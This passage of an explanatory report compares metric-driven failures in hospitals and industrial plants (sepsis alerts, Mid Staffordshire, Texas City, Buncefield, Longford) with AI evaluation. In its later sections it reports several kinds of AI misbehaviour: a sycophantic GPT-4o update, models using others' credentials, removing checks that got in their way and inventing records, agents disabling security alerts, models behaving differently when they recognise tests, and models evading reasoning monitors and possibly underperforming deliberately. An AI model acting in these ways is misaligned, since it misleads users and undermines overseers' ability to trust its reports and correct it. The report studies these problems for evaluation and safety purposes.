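| Sepsis at any later point in the visit, for a particular score | 0.83 | 31% | 24% |

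The 2 per cent means that staff would have to assess about 43 alerts to find one followed by sepsis within four hours. The figure is low partly because a warning more than four hours ahead counts as an error. Suppose a patient develops sepsis 48 hours after arriving. The model has by then produced 192 scores, and only the last 16 fall within four hours of the sepsis. If all 192 are above the threshold, 176 count as false alarms, although the patient did develop sepsis.

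The 92 and 2 per cent figures are both valid, and which figure matters depends on what the hospital does with an alert. If staff put the patient on a list for closer observation, it is the 24 per cent figure. If the alert sends a doctor to the bedside at once, the four-hour figure is closer to what the doctor will experience. A doctor who has answered 40 false alarms is likely to be slower to answer the next one.

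Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even wider gap at three hospitals near Boston, where version 2 was running without showing its alerts to staff. Its AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. They argue that the usual method of counting each patient once overstates the model's performance. For patients who developed sepsis, their per-patient calculation used the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, which left out any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home sooner, which left less time for false alarms. Unlike all four of Wong's health systems, these hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, so the lower figure does not apply to Wong's sites.

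Hospitals often silence further alerts for several hours after one sounds, and Wong and colleagues recommend some form of this to reduce the burden on staff. Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing alerts for eight hours reduced the AUROC per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53. Early false alarms are common in patients who later develop sepsis, and each one can suppress a later alert that would have been timely.

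### Patients outside the evaluation

Even Wong and colleagues' careful evaluation of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model left out between 9.8 and 30.1 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Epic advises against relying on this version during a patient's first hour in hospital if the result of a basic blood test is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no result.

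The exclusion is reasonable because the model had no usable score for these patients before their sepsis began, but it means that the detection rate does not cover all sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, where 30.1 per cent of cases were excluded, the model detected 60 per cent of the remaining 69.9 per cent, or about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases. A hospital that expected the model to monitor every patient would need another way to find the rest, such as faster blood tests.

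The definition of sepsis leaves a less visible gap. To count as a case, a patient needed an order for a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so somebody must have suspected an infection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes patients with sepsis who were never treated. A warning would have been most valuable for these patients, but if the model also missed them, its measured detection rate would be no lower.

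A model can also accurately predict the wrong target. Sánchez describes a commercial program that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores for need. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this problem. Researchers who examined the program calculated that using a direct measure of illness instead would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

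### Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital in England went without basic care while the trust that ran it focused on national targets and its finances. No predictive model was involved. Robert Francis, the barrister who led the public inquiry, reported in 2013 that staff had left patients in soiled bedclothes, put water out of their reach and failed to help those who could not feed themselves. In the emergency department, untrained staff decided how urgently patients needed to be seen.

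Francis mainly blamed the trust's board for pursuing waiting-time targets, a balanced budget and the greater independence of foundation trust status at the expense of acceptable care. In 2006–07, the board set out to save £10 million and cut more than 150 posts at a hospital that was already short of nurses.

One of the targets required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. Patients care about waiting times, but the target did not measure whether they were fed or treated properly once they reached a ward. The recorded times were also unreliable. A nurse told Francis that staff regularly falsified them to avoid missing the target, and others described a fear of losing their jobs over it.

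The board had contrary evidence. Patients and relatives complained, and in January 2007 a review by the Royal College of Surgeons called the surgical department "dysfunctional". In February 2008 the regulator Monitor granted the trust foundation status. Francis criticised a culture that gave more weight to good news about the service than to signs of trouble. He also found that the many organisations responsible for supervising the hospital tended to assume somebody else was monitoring it.

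One of the clearest warnings was a number. In April 2007 a published comparison of English hospitals gave the trust a standardised mortality ratio of 127, meaning that 27 per cent more patients had died than the national average would predict for similar patients. The trust's managers attributed the figure to errors in how staff had recorded diagnoses. Such errors do distort mortality ratios, so the explanation was plausible, like the shift supervisor's explanation for the hot pipe at Three Mile Island. The trust could have tested it by examining the care on the wards, but put its effort into correcting the records.

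The four-hour target alone cannot explain what happened at Stafford, since every emergency department in England had to meet it and most hospitals did not fail in this way. Staff cuts, weak management and a tolerance of poor care made Stafford different. The target gave the board a result to pursue and report while these problems got worse.

In March 2008 the Healthcare Commission, which regulated the quality of care, opened an investigation after further warnings about death rates and a campaign by relatives. Its inspectors observed the wards and interviewed patients and staff, and their report a year later made the failures public. Newspapers then published estimates that between 400 and 1,200 patients had died unnecessarily. Francis declined to endorse any such estimate, because a mortality ratio cannot show how many deaths, or which ones, resulted from poor care.

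## What happened in refineries and other industrial plants?

Refineries and chemical plants have to prevent two very different kinds of accident. One is injuries to individual workers, such as falls from ladders and burns from hot pipes. The other is the release of a large amount of something flammable or toxic, and engineers call the prevention of such releases process safety. A large site has enough injuries for managers to see a new figure every month, but most plants go for decades without a disastrous release, so managers have no comparable figure for those.

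In July 2004 the managers of BP's Texas City refinery reported its lowest injury rate ever. On 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

### How the tower at Texas City overfilled

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the morning of the explosion in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Operators were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated liquid hydrocarbons into lighter and heavier parts. The tower's level gauge covered only about five feet near the bottom and could not measure levels above nine feet. The written procedure called for a level halfway up the gauge's range. Operators usually filled past that, because a low level could cut the flow to the furnace and stop the restart. In the previous five years, the level had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of restarts.

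The night shift filled the tower to the top of the gauge's range and stopped. One alarm went off at 72 per cent, as operators expected. A second, separate alarm should have gone off at about 78 per cent, but worn parts had jammed it.

The day operator knew what the night shift had done only from a brief logbook entry. After a confused exchange about which storage tanks were full, he believed he should not send the heavy liquid to storage, so he closed the valve that let it out of the tower. The restart resumed at 9:51 a.m. For about three hours, liquid flowed into the tower and almost none came out, but his screen showed the level slowly falling.

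| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The gauge measured the liquid's level by how strongly the liquid pushed up on a cylinder hanging in it. Once the liquid covered the cylinder, adding more did not increase the push. Meanwhile, the furnace was heating the liquid, which made it less dense and weakened the push, so the reading fell as the tower filled. The refinery's records also gave the wrong density for the liquid, which probably led technicians to calibrate the gauge incorrectly.

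The operator had seen the level drop in earlier restarts as the tower warmed up, so the reading looked normal to him. The second alarm had not sounded, and he took that as confirmation. Nobody could check the level by eye because the window on the side of the tower had been too dirty to read for several years.

The operator also had flow readings, which showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outlet valve was closed, as he knew, so the second figure was wrong. But even that figure implied that the tower was gaining more than 600 barrels an hour, which is hard to reconcile with a falling level. The two flows appeared on different screens, and no display showed the difference. The operator was also running two other units. BP estimated that the three together took up 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal conditions. The only supervisor on duty who was familiar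 with this unit had left at 10:47 a.m. because of a family emergency.

At 12:41 p.m. the pressure rose because the liquid was compressing the gas above it. The crew blamed overheating, which had raised the pressure in earlier restarts. They vented some gas, turned down the furnace and began to open the outlet valve. Opening the valve was the right response, but it made matters worse at first because the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the liquid coming in. The tower's contents expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14 p.m. Relief valves sent nearly 52,000 gallons to a drum with an open stack. The drum overflowed, and liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. All the dead were in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

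BP's own investigation stressed that its staff had not followed procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The CSB agreed that they had not, but found that most of the 19 restarts in the previous five years had also departed from the procedures, so operators who broke them were following normal practice.

The refinery's safety reviews had also relied on the instruments. One review concluded that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario, because the tower had a level gauge and an alarm. Yet nobody put either instrument on the list of critical equipment, and they received little effective maintenance. The drum also had an alarm, which technicians usually tested by pushing its float up with a rod. The float was probably too damaged for liquid to lift it, but the rod could still set off the alarm.

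### Why the injury rate was reassuring

The official American injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers each year. BP used the same formula but also counted each death as one injury.

Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 injuries a year, or 1 per 100 workers. Better gloves and handrails reduce this to 14, or 0.7 per 100. Over the same period, neglected maintenance raises the annual chance of an explosion from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. In 19 years out of 20 there is still no explosion, and the managers see only that injuries have fallen by 30 per cent. A more accurate injury count would not show them that an explosion has become more likely.

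BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining said that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. By then they had plenty of contrary evidence. Loss-of-containment incidents, in which a substance escapes from the equipment meant to hold it, had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees reported in January 2005 an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's own safety plan, dated 15 March 2005, warned that the site would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever.

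BP also commissioned a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to review all five of its American refineries. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel adds in its report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) that a long period without an accident can mislead people in the same way, because they "can forget to be afraid".

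Another possible explanation is that executives relied on the injury rate more because it was convenient than because they misread it. BP set out to cut budgets by 25 per cent in 1999 and again in 2005, and the refinery's manager won back less than half of the second cut. The consultants observed that managers were judged on injuries that happened while they were in charge, whereas the consequences of underspending on equipment might not appear until their successors had taken over. Both explanations could be true, since executives looking for savings have less reason to question a number that makes the cuts look harmless.

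The federal workplace safety regulator had a similar problem. It focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and the CSB found that this had reduced its attention to rarer disasters.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, senior managers from BP and the drilling company Transocean flew to the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico. They came partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury, one that keeps somebody off work. That evening, gas burst out of the well and exploded, killing 11 people.

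In the hours before the explosion, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. They lowered the pressure in the well and watched whether it built up again, which would mean that oil and gas were getting in. The pressure in the drill pipe repeatedly built up, to as much as 1,400 pounds per square inch, but a second pipe showed no flow. The crew accepted the second result and attributed the first to a "bladder effect", supposedly caused by heavy fluid higher up. The presidential commission that investigated the spill rejected this explanation. It also found that neither the industry nor the regulator had a standard procedure for interpreting the test.

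The visitors toured the drilling area while the crew were discussing these readings. According to later testimony, they asked about hazards such as slips and falls. One of them sensed some confusion over the test and suggested that the rig's senior manager stay behind to help. That visitor later asked how the test had gone and got a thumbs-up. The visitors had enough drilling experience to ask for the actual pressures, though nobody can know whether they would have interpreted them correctly.

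Nine of the dead worked for Transocean. In 2011 the company told its shareholders that, by its own statistical measures, 2010 had been its best year ever for safety. After public criticism, its executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

### Two protections at Buncefield

The injury rate misled managers because it measured the wrong hazard. Equipment at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, did measure the relevant hazard. A petrol tank there had a gauge with three alarms and a separate switch meant to stop the flow if the gauge failed. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators for major hazards, explains what went wrong.

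At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. All three alarms took their reading from the gauge, so none could go off. The supervisors usually waited for an alarm before acting, and on the only screen, the display for this tank was hidden behind the displays for other tanks. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, shortly after 6:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

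The system also had a function that could warn operators when fuel was not moving as intended. Investigation data suggest that the function was not set up correctly for this tank, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The separate switch did not depend on the gauge, and technicians tested it periodically. They raised a lever to set off the alarm circuit, then returned it to the horizontal. If the lever dropped below the horizontal, the switch could no longer detect a full tank. The manufacturer had intended a padlock to hold the lever in place but had not told the installers this. They apparently thought the padlock was there to deter tampering, and left it off. Without it, a technician could confirm that the alarm worked and then disable the switch by leaving the lever too low.

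The supervisors knew the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. They often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. They didn't always record the fault, so the operations manager didn't know how often it happened.

A gauge that sticks every week is tolerable if a good switch backs it up. Suppose the switch fails one time in 100. If the gauge sticks 50 times a year, both would fail together about once every two years, and even then the tank would overflow only if it was nearly full and nobody noticed. With the switch disabled, safety depended every week on somebody noticing that a line on a screen had stopped moving. Operating staff did not trust the switch, although it passed its maintenance tests. None of them knew that it needed the padlock, and managers never considered the weaknesses of the gauge and the switch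 together.

One contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch. Total, the oil company that ran the site, evaluated the contractor on personal protection on site but not on technical ability. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the depot's independent audits focused on whether a management system existed and did not check whether anybody was using it or whether it worked.

### Favourable audits at Longford

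An earlier accident in Australia had exposed the same weakness in auditing. On 25 September 1998, pumps stopped at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, cutting off hot oil to a heat exchanger. Cold liquid kept flowing through the exchanger and made its metal brittle, and it cracked when the hot oil returned. The Chemical Engineer's *20 years on from Australia’s infamous gas explosion, what have we learned* reports that the explosions and fire killed two employees and injured eight, and that the state's full gas supply was not restored until 14 October.

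Neither the operators' statements nor their actions supported a former plant manager's claim that they knew losing the oil was dangerous, according to Clarke's (2000) summary of the inquiry's findings. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* reports that the Royal Commission investigating the accident said the ultimate cause was Esso's failure to give its employees the necessary knowledge.

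About six months before the explosion, a team from Esso's parent company, Exxon, assessed Esso's safety management system and reported favourably on it. Yet Esso had postponed, and never carried out, a systematic study of the hazards in that part of the plant. Operators commonly ignored alarms and did not report process upsets, including an earlier incident in which equipment became abnormally cold. The favourable report did not lead anybody to correct these problems.

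In *Lessons from Longford*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2000), an expert witness at the inquiry, lists deficient auditing among the causes of the accident. He argues that senior managers should distrust an audit that contains only good news, because every large organisation has faults and a thorough audit would find some. An assessor who works from a company's documents will also miss whatever its staff do not write down. At Longford, the incident reports that could have pointed an assessor to the danger did not exist.

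The system itself may have got in the way. The Royal Commission called it repetitive, circular and impenetrable. Clarke says it had become an end in itself, and that people took improving the system to mean improving safety. This is surrogation, although a set of documents stood in for safety here rather than a number.

Accident inquiries have biases too. Hopkins (2003), in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, observes that the parties at the Royal Commission selected causes according to self-interest, legal liability or the aim of preventing another accident. Anyone looking for preventable causes will usually find a flawed management system, and plants that never explode may have equally poor audits. The missing hazard study is more firmly linked to the accident than the poor audits are, because such a study is meant to examine what happens when a flow stops.

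More measurement might have helped with the operators' lack of knowledge. Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers, concludes that a company cannot know the value of its training until it measures whether operators can diagnose abnormal plant behaviour.

### Alarm floods

Operators at Texas City and Buncefield had too few alarms when they needed them, but too many can be just as bad. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. For several hours, operators pumped liquid into a tower whose outlet was shut, although their instruments showed it was open. The resulting explosion injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

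If an operator needs 30 seconds to read an alarm, acknowledge it and decide what to do, two operators could deal with 44 of the 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or 16 per cent. If only one alarm pointed to the blocked outlet and nothing made it stand out, they would probably never get to it. An inspector who read the log afterwards would still find that the system had issued the right warning.

Engineers call this an alarm flood. It can happen even if every alarm is sensible, because engineers usually choose alarms one at a time, but a single blocked outlet can push dozens of temperatures, pressures and levels past their limits at once. A widely used British guideline suggests a limit of about ten alarms in the ten minutes after an upset, but plants still exceed it. In 2022, operators at a BP refinery in Ohio let liquid overfill a vessel that normally held only vapour, and the resulting fire killed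 two employees, according to AIHA's *CSB* (2024). Investigators counted more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire.

After Milford Haven, the Health and Safety Executive recommended an overview screen that compares what goes into a unit with what comes out, and a device that automatically stops the feed to an overfull tower. It made these recommendations to the whole British industry, including BP, in 1997. Eight years later, the tower at Texas City had neither. Hundreds of alarms registered there at 1:20:04 p.m., the moment of the explosion.

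With an automatic cut-off, operators don't have to pick out the right alarm, so in this case more automation is part of the remedy for people's trust in instruments. But Buncefield had an automatic cut-off, and it failed. A plant that installs one must still test it regularly, in a way that does not disable it.

### Measuring process safety separately

The industry's main reply to Texas City was to measure process safety directly. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard known as RP 754, which sorts indicators into four tiers:

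- Tier 1 counts the more serious releases of dangerous material.
- Tier 2 counts less serious releases.
- Tier 3 counts occasions that tested the plant's defences, such as a level that went beyond its safe limit.
- Tier 4 covers whether people are doing the work that keeps a plant safe, for example whether inspections are on schedule.

Texas City had earlier events that such indicators could have recorded. The restarts in which the tower's level went off the scale might have counted under Tier 3, and the CSB found eight earlier serious releases from the same stack. The COMAH Competent Authority believes that a few fairly simple indicators would have alerted managers to the underlying problems at Buncefield.

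These judgements were made in hindsight. Loss-of-containment incidents at Texas City rose by 52 per cent in two years and an explosion followed, but people examined those figures closely because of the explosion. To learn whether a rise in such incidents predicts disasters, researchers would also need to know how often it occurs at refineries that have no disaster.

This is hard to test because major accidents are rare. Suppose there are 130 refineries with an average accident risk of 1 per cent a year, and that the half with worse indicators have twice as many accidents as the other half. Researchers would need about 70 accidents to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 1.3 accidents a year, that would take more than 50 years. They could get an answer sooner by testing whether the indicators predict small releases, but small releases may have different causes from large ones.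 A company that judged its risk of an explosion by counting leaking pump seals could repeat the mistake BP made with injuries.

People can also game the new indicators. BP already used one of them at Texas City, the share of process-safety actions (such as repairs recommended after an incident) that staff completed. This rate fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, and the manager responsible said it had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. That suggests that tying bonuses to an indicator raises it. But the refinery allowed maintenance staff to close a job without finishing the work, so a higher rate would not necessarily have meant a safer plant.

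The rate could be misleading even if nobody manipulated it. A hazard study in 1993 recommended checking that the unit's relief valves were the right size. The following year an engineer read a contractor's report, wrongly concluded that it covered all the pipes from the valves to the drum, and used it to justify closing the action. The report had left out the pipe from the tower that later overflowed. Another study in 2003 recommended a new review of the relief valves, due by 31 March 2005. The explosion happened eight days before the deadline, so a count of overdue actions would not have included the review.

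## Do AI developers let evaluation scores overrule expert testers?

At least one developer, OpenAI, has done so by its own account. In April 2025 it launched an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because the test results were good, although some expert testers felt that something was off. It began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company decided to launch it.

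### The GPT-4o update

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, but also agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI treated this as a safety problem, partly because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The fault came from training. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to give more high-scoring ones. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new score and several other changes had each looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

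OpenAI then put the combined model through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | Did not block the launch |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
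| Expert testing, known in the company as "vibe checks" | Whatever experienced staff noticed while using the model | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

None of the evaluations measured sycophancy, so the good scores did not show whether the model had this fault. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

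The A/B test was probably misleading, because it partly counted the same thumbs-up reactions that had helped to cause the problem during training. Suppose an angry user announces a plan to resign that afternoon, then gives a thumbs-down to a cautious answer and a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic one. The test would count the worse answer as an improvement. Adding more users to the test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

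The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in GPT-4o either, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of the testers' impressions alone. It released the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had reacted well.

As with Challenger, the people with doubts had no number to support them. But Thiokol's engineers could explain what they feared and why, while OpenAI's testers could only say that the model felt wrong. OpenAI also does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. If they felt that way about most updates, their unease was a poor guide. OpenAI could also have delayed the launch for a few days and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them, which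 would have been much less disruptive than cancelling it.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said that the testers had noticed a problem that its other checks missed. It started adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and an A/B test looks good. The new evaluations should catch sycophancy next time, but the promise matters more for faults that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI did not say how strong the testers' doubts would have to be to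 block a launch.

### Code that passes the tests

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study measuring how often tests and experts disagree about computer code.

METR used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, an AI model writes a change to the code, and an automated grader runs tests to see whether the change works. In a real project, a maintainer would read the change before deciding whether to accept it into the software. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

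The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68 per cent of these, so METR adjusted the AI results to allow for their inconsistency. If a model's code passes the automated tests on 60 problems out of 100, and the maintainers would accept 24 of those changes, METR divides 24 by 0.68 to get about 35. This reduces the gap between the tests and the maintainers from 36 points to 25.

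The actual gap was about 35 points before the adjustment and 24 points after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem, and others broke other parts of the software. Many worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

Because the maintainers did not have their usual testing tools, METR told them that the code had passed an automated grader. If knowing this made them more lenient, METR underestimated the gap.

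METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected change. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations have followed it, so the 24-point gap may be out of date. METR also found that grader scores were rising faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but this result was weak and depended on which models METR included.

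The 68 per cent baseline makes it hard to treat the maintainers' judgements as correct, because they rejected nearly a third of the human-written code that their own projects had accepted. But most of these disagreements seem to have been about minor details, since the maintainers rated about 85 per cent of the human-written changes as at least 80 per cent of the way to acceptable. METR found a similar gap when it counted AI-written changes as successful if they were more than 80 per cent of the way there.

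### Tests that reject correct answers

METR found few cases where tests rejected good code. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and would have accepted a change for only one problem. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a 2026 audit, found both tests that rejected good code and tests that passed bad code.

The audit covered 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI had recommended after finding serious faults in SWE-bench Verified. Over eight months, the leading models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated them, a researcher made the final judgement and classed 200 as broken. Software engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is faulty and has withdrawn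 its recommendation.

Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, so a model could solve the problem and still fail. Others checked only some of the stated requirements, so an incomplete solution could pass.

If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model with a pass rate of 80.3 per cent must have earned at least 10 of those points on broken tasks. Some of that work may have been good, but the score can't show how much. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the score, because tests that are too strict lower it and tests that are too lenient raise it.

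Whether it is worse for a score to be too high or too low depends on the decision. A firm that buys a coding tool loses money if the tool's score is too high. But when a developer uses a score to confirm that a model is not yet capable enough to be dangerous, a score that is too low is the greater risk. OpenAI says that capability measurements inform its decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models.

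The audit also supports measurement, because OpenAI used AI to examine a benchmark more thoroughly than would have been practical before. The engineers still found more faults than the AI agents did, especially lenient tests. The engineers named lenient tests as the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents. A lenient test may be harder to notice because nobody has a reason to investigate a pass.

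### When a model does the grading

AI models produce far more answers than people can read, so developers often have one model grade another's. The grading model can assess qualities that a simple test cannot measure, such as whether a summary is honest, but it can also mark the other model's mistakes as correct.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with models that look for security flaws in code. They took pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a flaw and the other with the flaw repaired, and added notes from a program that analyses code. In some cases they made the notes false, giving either a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. The models could see the code, so they could have discovered that either kind of note was wrong.

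The false assurances did much more damage than the false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same parts of the code, they reduced the share of real flaws that one model detected by 11 percentage points. In a second round with seven other models, that share fell by 13 to 19 points for four of them. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

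This combination is bad for anyone relying on the models to find flaws, because a flaw stays in the software when a model wrongly classifies the code as safe, whereas a false alarm only leads to some extra checking.

In an early trial, Liu and Gao had one model judge 30 pairs of functions. Without notes, it judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs. When they gave it true notes as a checklist, it did so in only five or six. After completing the checklist, the model was more likely to call the code safe, even though the list did not cover every possible fault. The sample is small, but the people who worked on the Nimrod safety case made a similar mistake with a finished document.

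Telling the models to be more sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction worked at first but failed on new data, much as the word "Verify" had no effect on Skitka's students. A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each note with the code, then judged the function with the notes it had refuted marked as such. When the notes gave false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

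The experiment used single functions taken out of their programs and did not test models that grade the behaviour of other models, so it is direct evidence about checking code but only indirect evidence about other kinds of AI grader.

AI can also do something closer to expert review. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes "auditor agents" that look for misbehaviour without a fixed set of questions. An agent gives a model a task, watches what it does, and changes the task to see whether the model will do something worse. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that got in their way, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI confirms findings that expose gaps in its evaluations, then builds fixed tests for them. However, the agents can report only what they recognise as a problem.

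### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and takes no shortcuts in those. In 1,000 tests, the developer will see about 2 shortcuts instead of 20 and estimate the rate at 0.2 per cent. As with Boeing's simulator test, more tests of the same kind would not correct the estimate.

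Test awareness can also make a model look worse. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how a test will judge them obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model might think a warning is an artificial obstacle that the tester wants it to overcome. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

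The problem is likely to get harder as models improve. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November 2026. The model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Reading that reasoning is one way developers try to find out whether a model has recognised a test.

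Developers can make tests more realistic by using real conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations and has a new model continue them. But if the task involves other software, another model has to simulate that software's replies, and inconsistencies in those replies can reveal to the new model that it is being tested.

Monitoring models during real work avoids the need for a convincing imitation of that work. OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of its models, and it found one agent that had turned off security alerts. A user had told the agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent applied this instruction to the alerts too. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors can miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that researchers at an AI company do not use models in the same way as everyone else.

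### What tests of the model leave out

Google DeepMind relied heavily on tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. It was also unclear whether the model would have more tools or a longer memory in real use than in the tests.

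The reviewers argued that a developer can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm by testing the product alone. It also needs assurance about its process and organisation, as aviation and the nuclear industry require. An airline buying an aircraft relies on test flights and on evidence that the factory builds every aircraft to the same standard and that an inspector who finds a fault can stop the work. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be evidence that staff repeat the tests after every change to a model and that a tester with doubts can reach someone with the power to delay a launch.

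One reason is that a test measures a model at a single moment. DeepMind's argument depended on the model being bad at certain things, but developers are working to improve some of the underlying abilities because they make AI products more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to include a statement of what observation would invalidate it.

They also questioned DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind compared the model to an employee under ordinary supervision. But an AI system can work faster than an employee and produce more than people can realistically review, and its supervisors are prone to automation bias and to fatigue from too many alerts.

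Evidence about an organisation can be as misleading as a test, though. Exxon's assessors approved of Esso's safety management about six months before the explosion at Longford. A developer could likewise write a procedure for hearing testers' doubts, pass an audit of the procedure and go on ignoring the testers. The reviewers recognise this danger, saying that a safety case helps only if people use it to understand the risks, not just to show compliance.

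The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias towards finding it safe. They had little contact with DeepMind and no access to its unpublished engineering documents, so some of the gaps they found may be in what DeepMind published rather than in what it did. They also held the argument to the standard for a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have meant it only as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument, which made their review possible.

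### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

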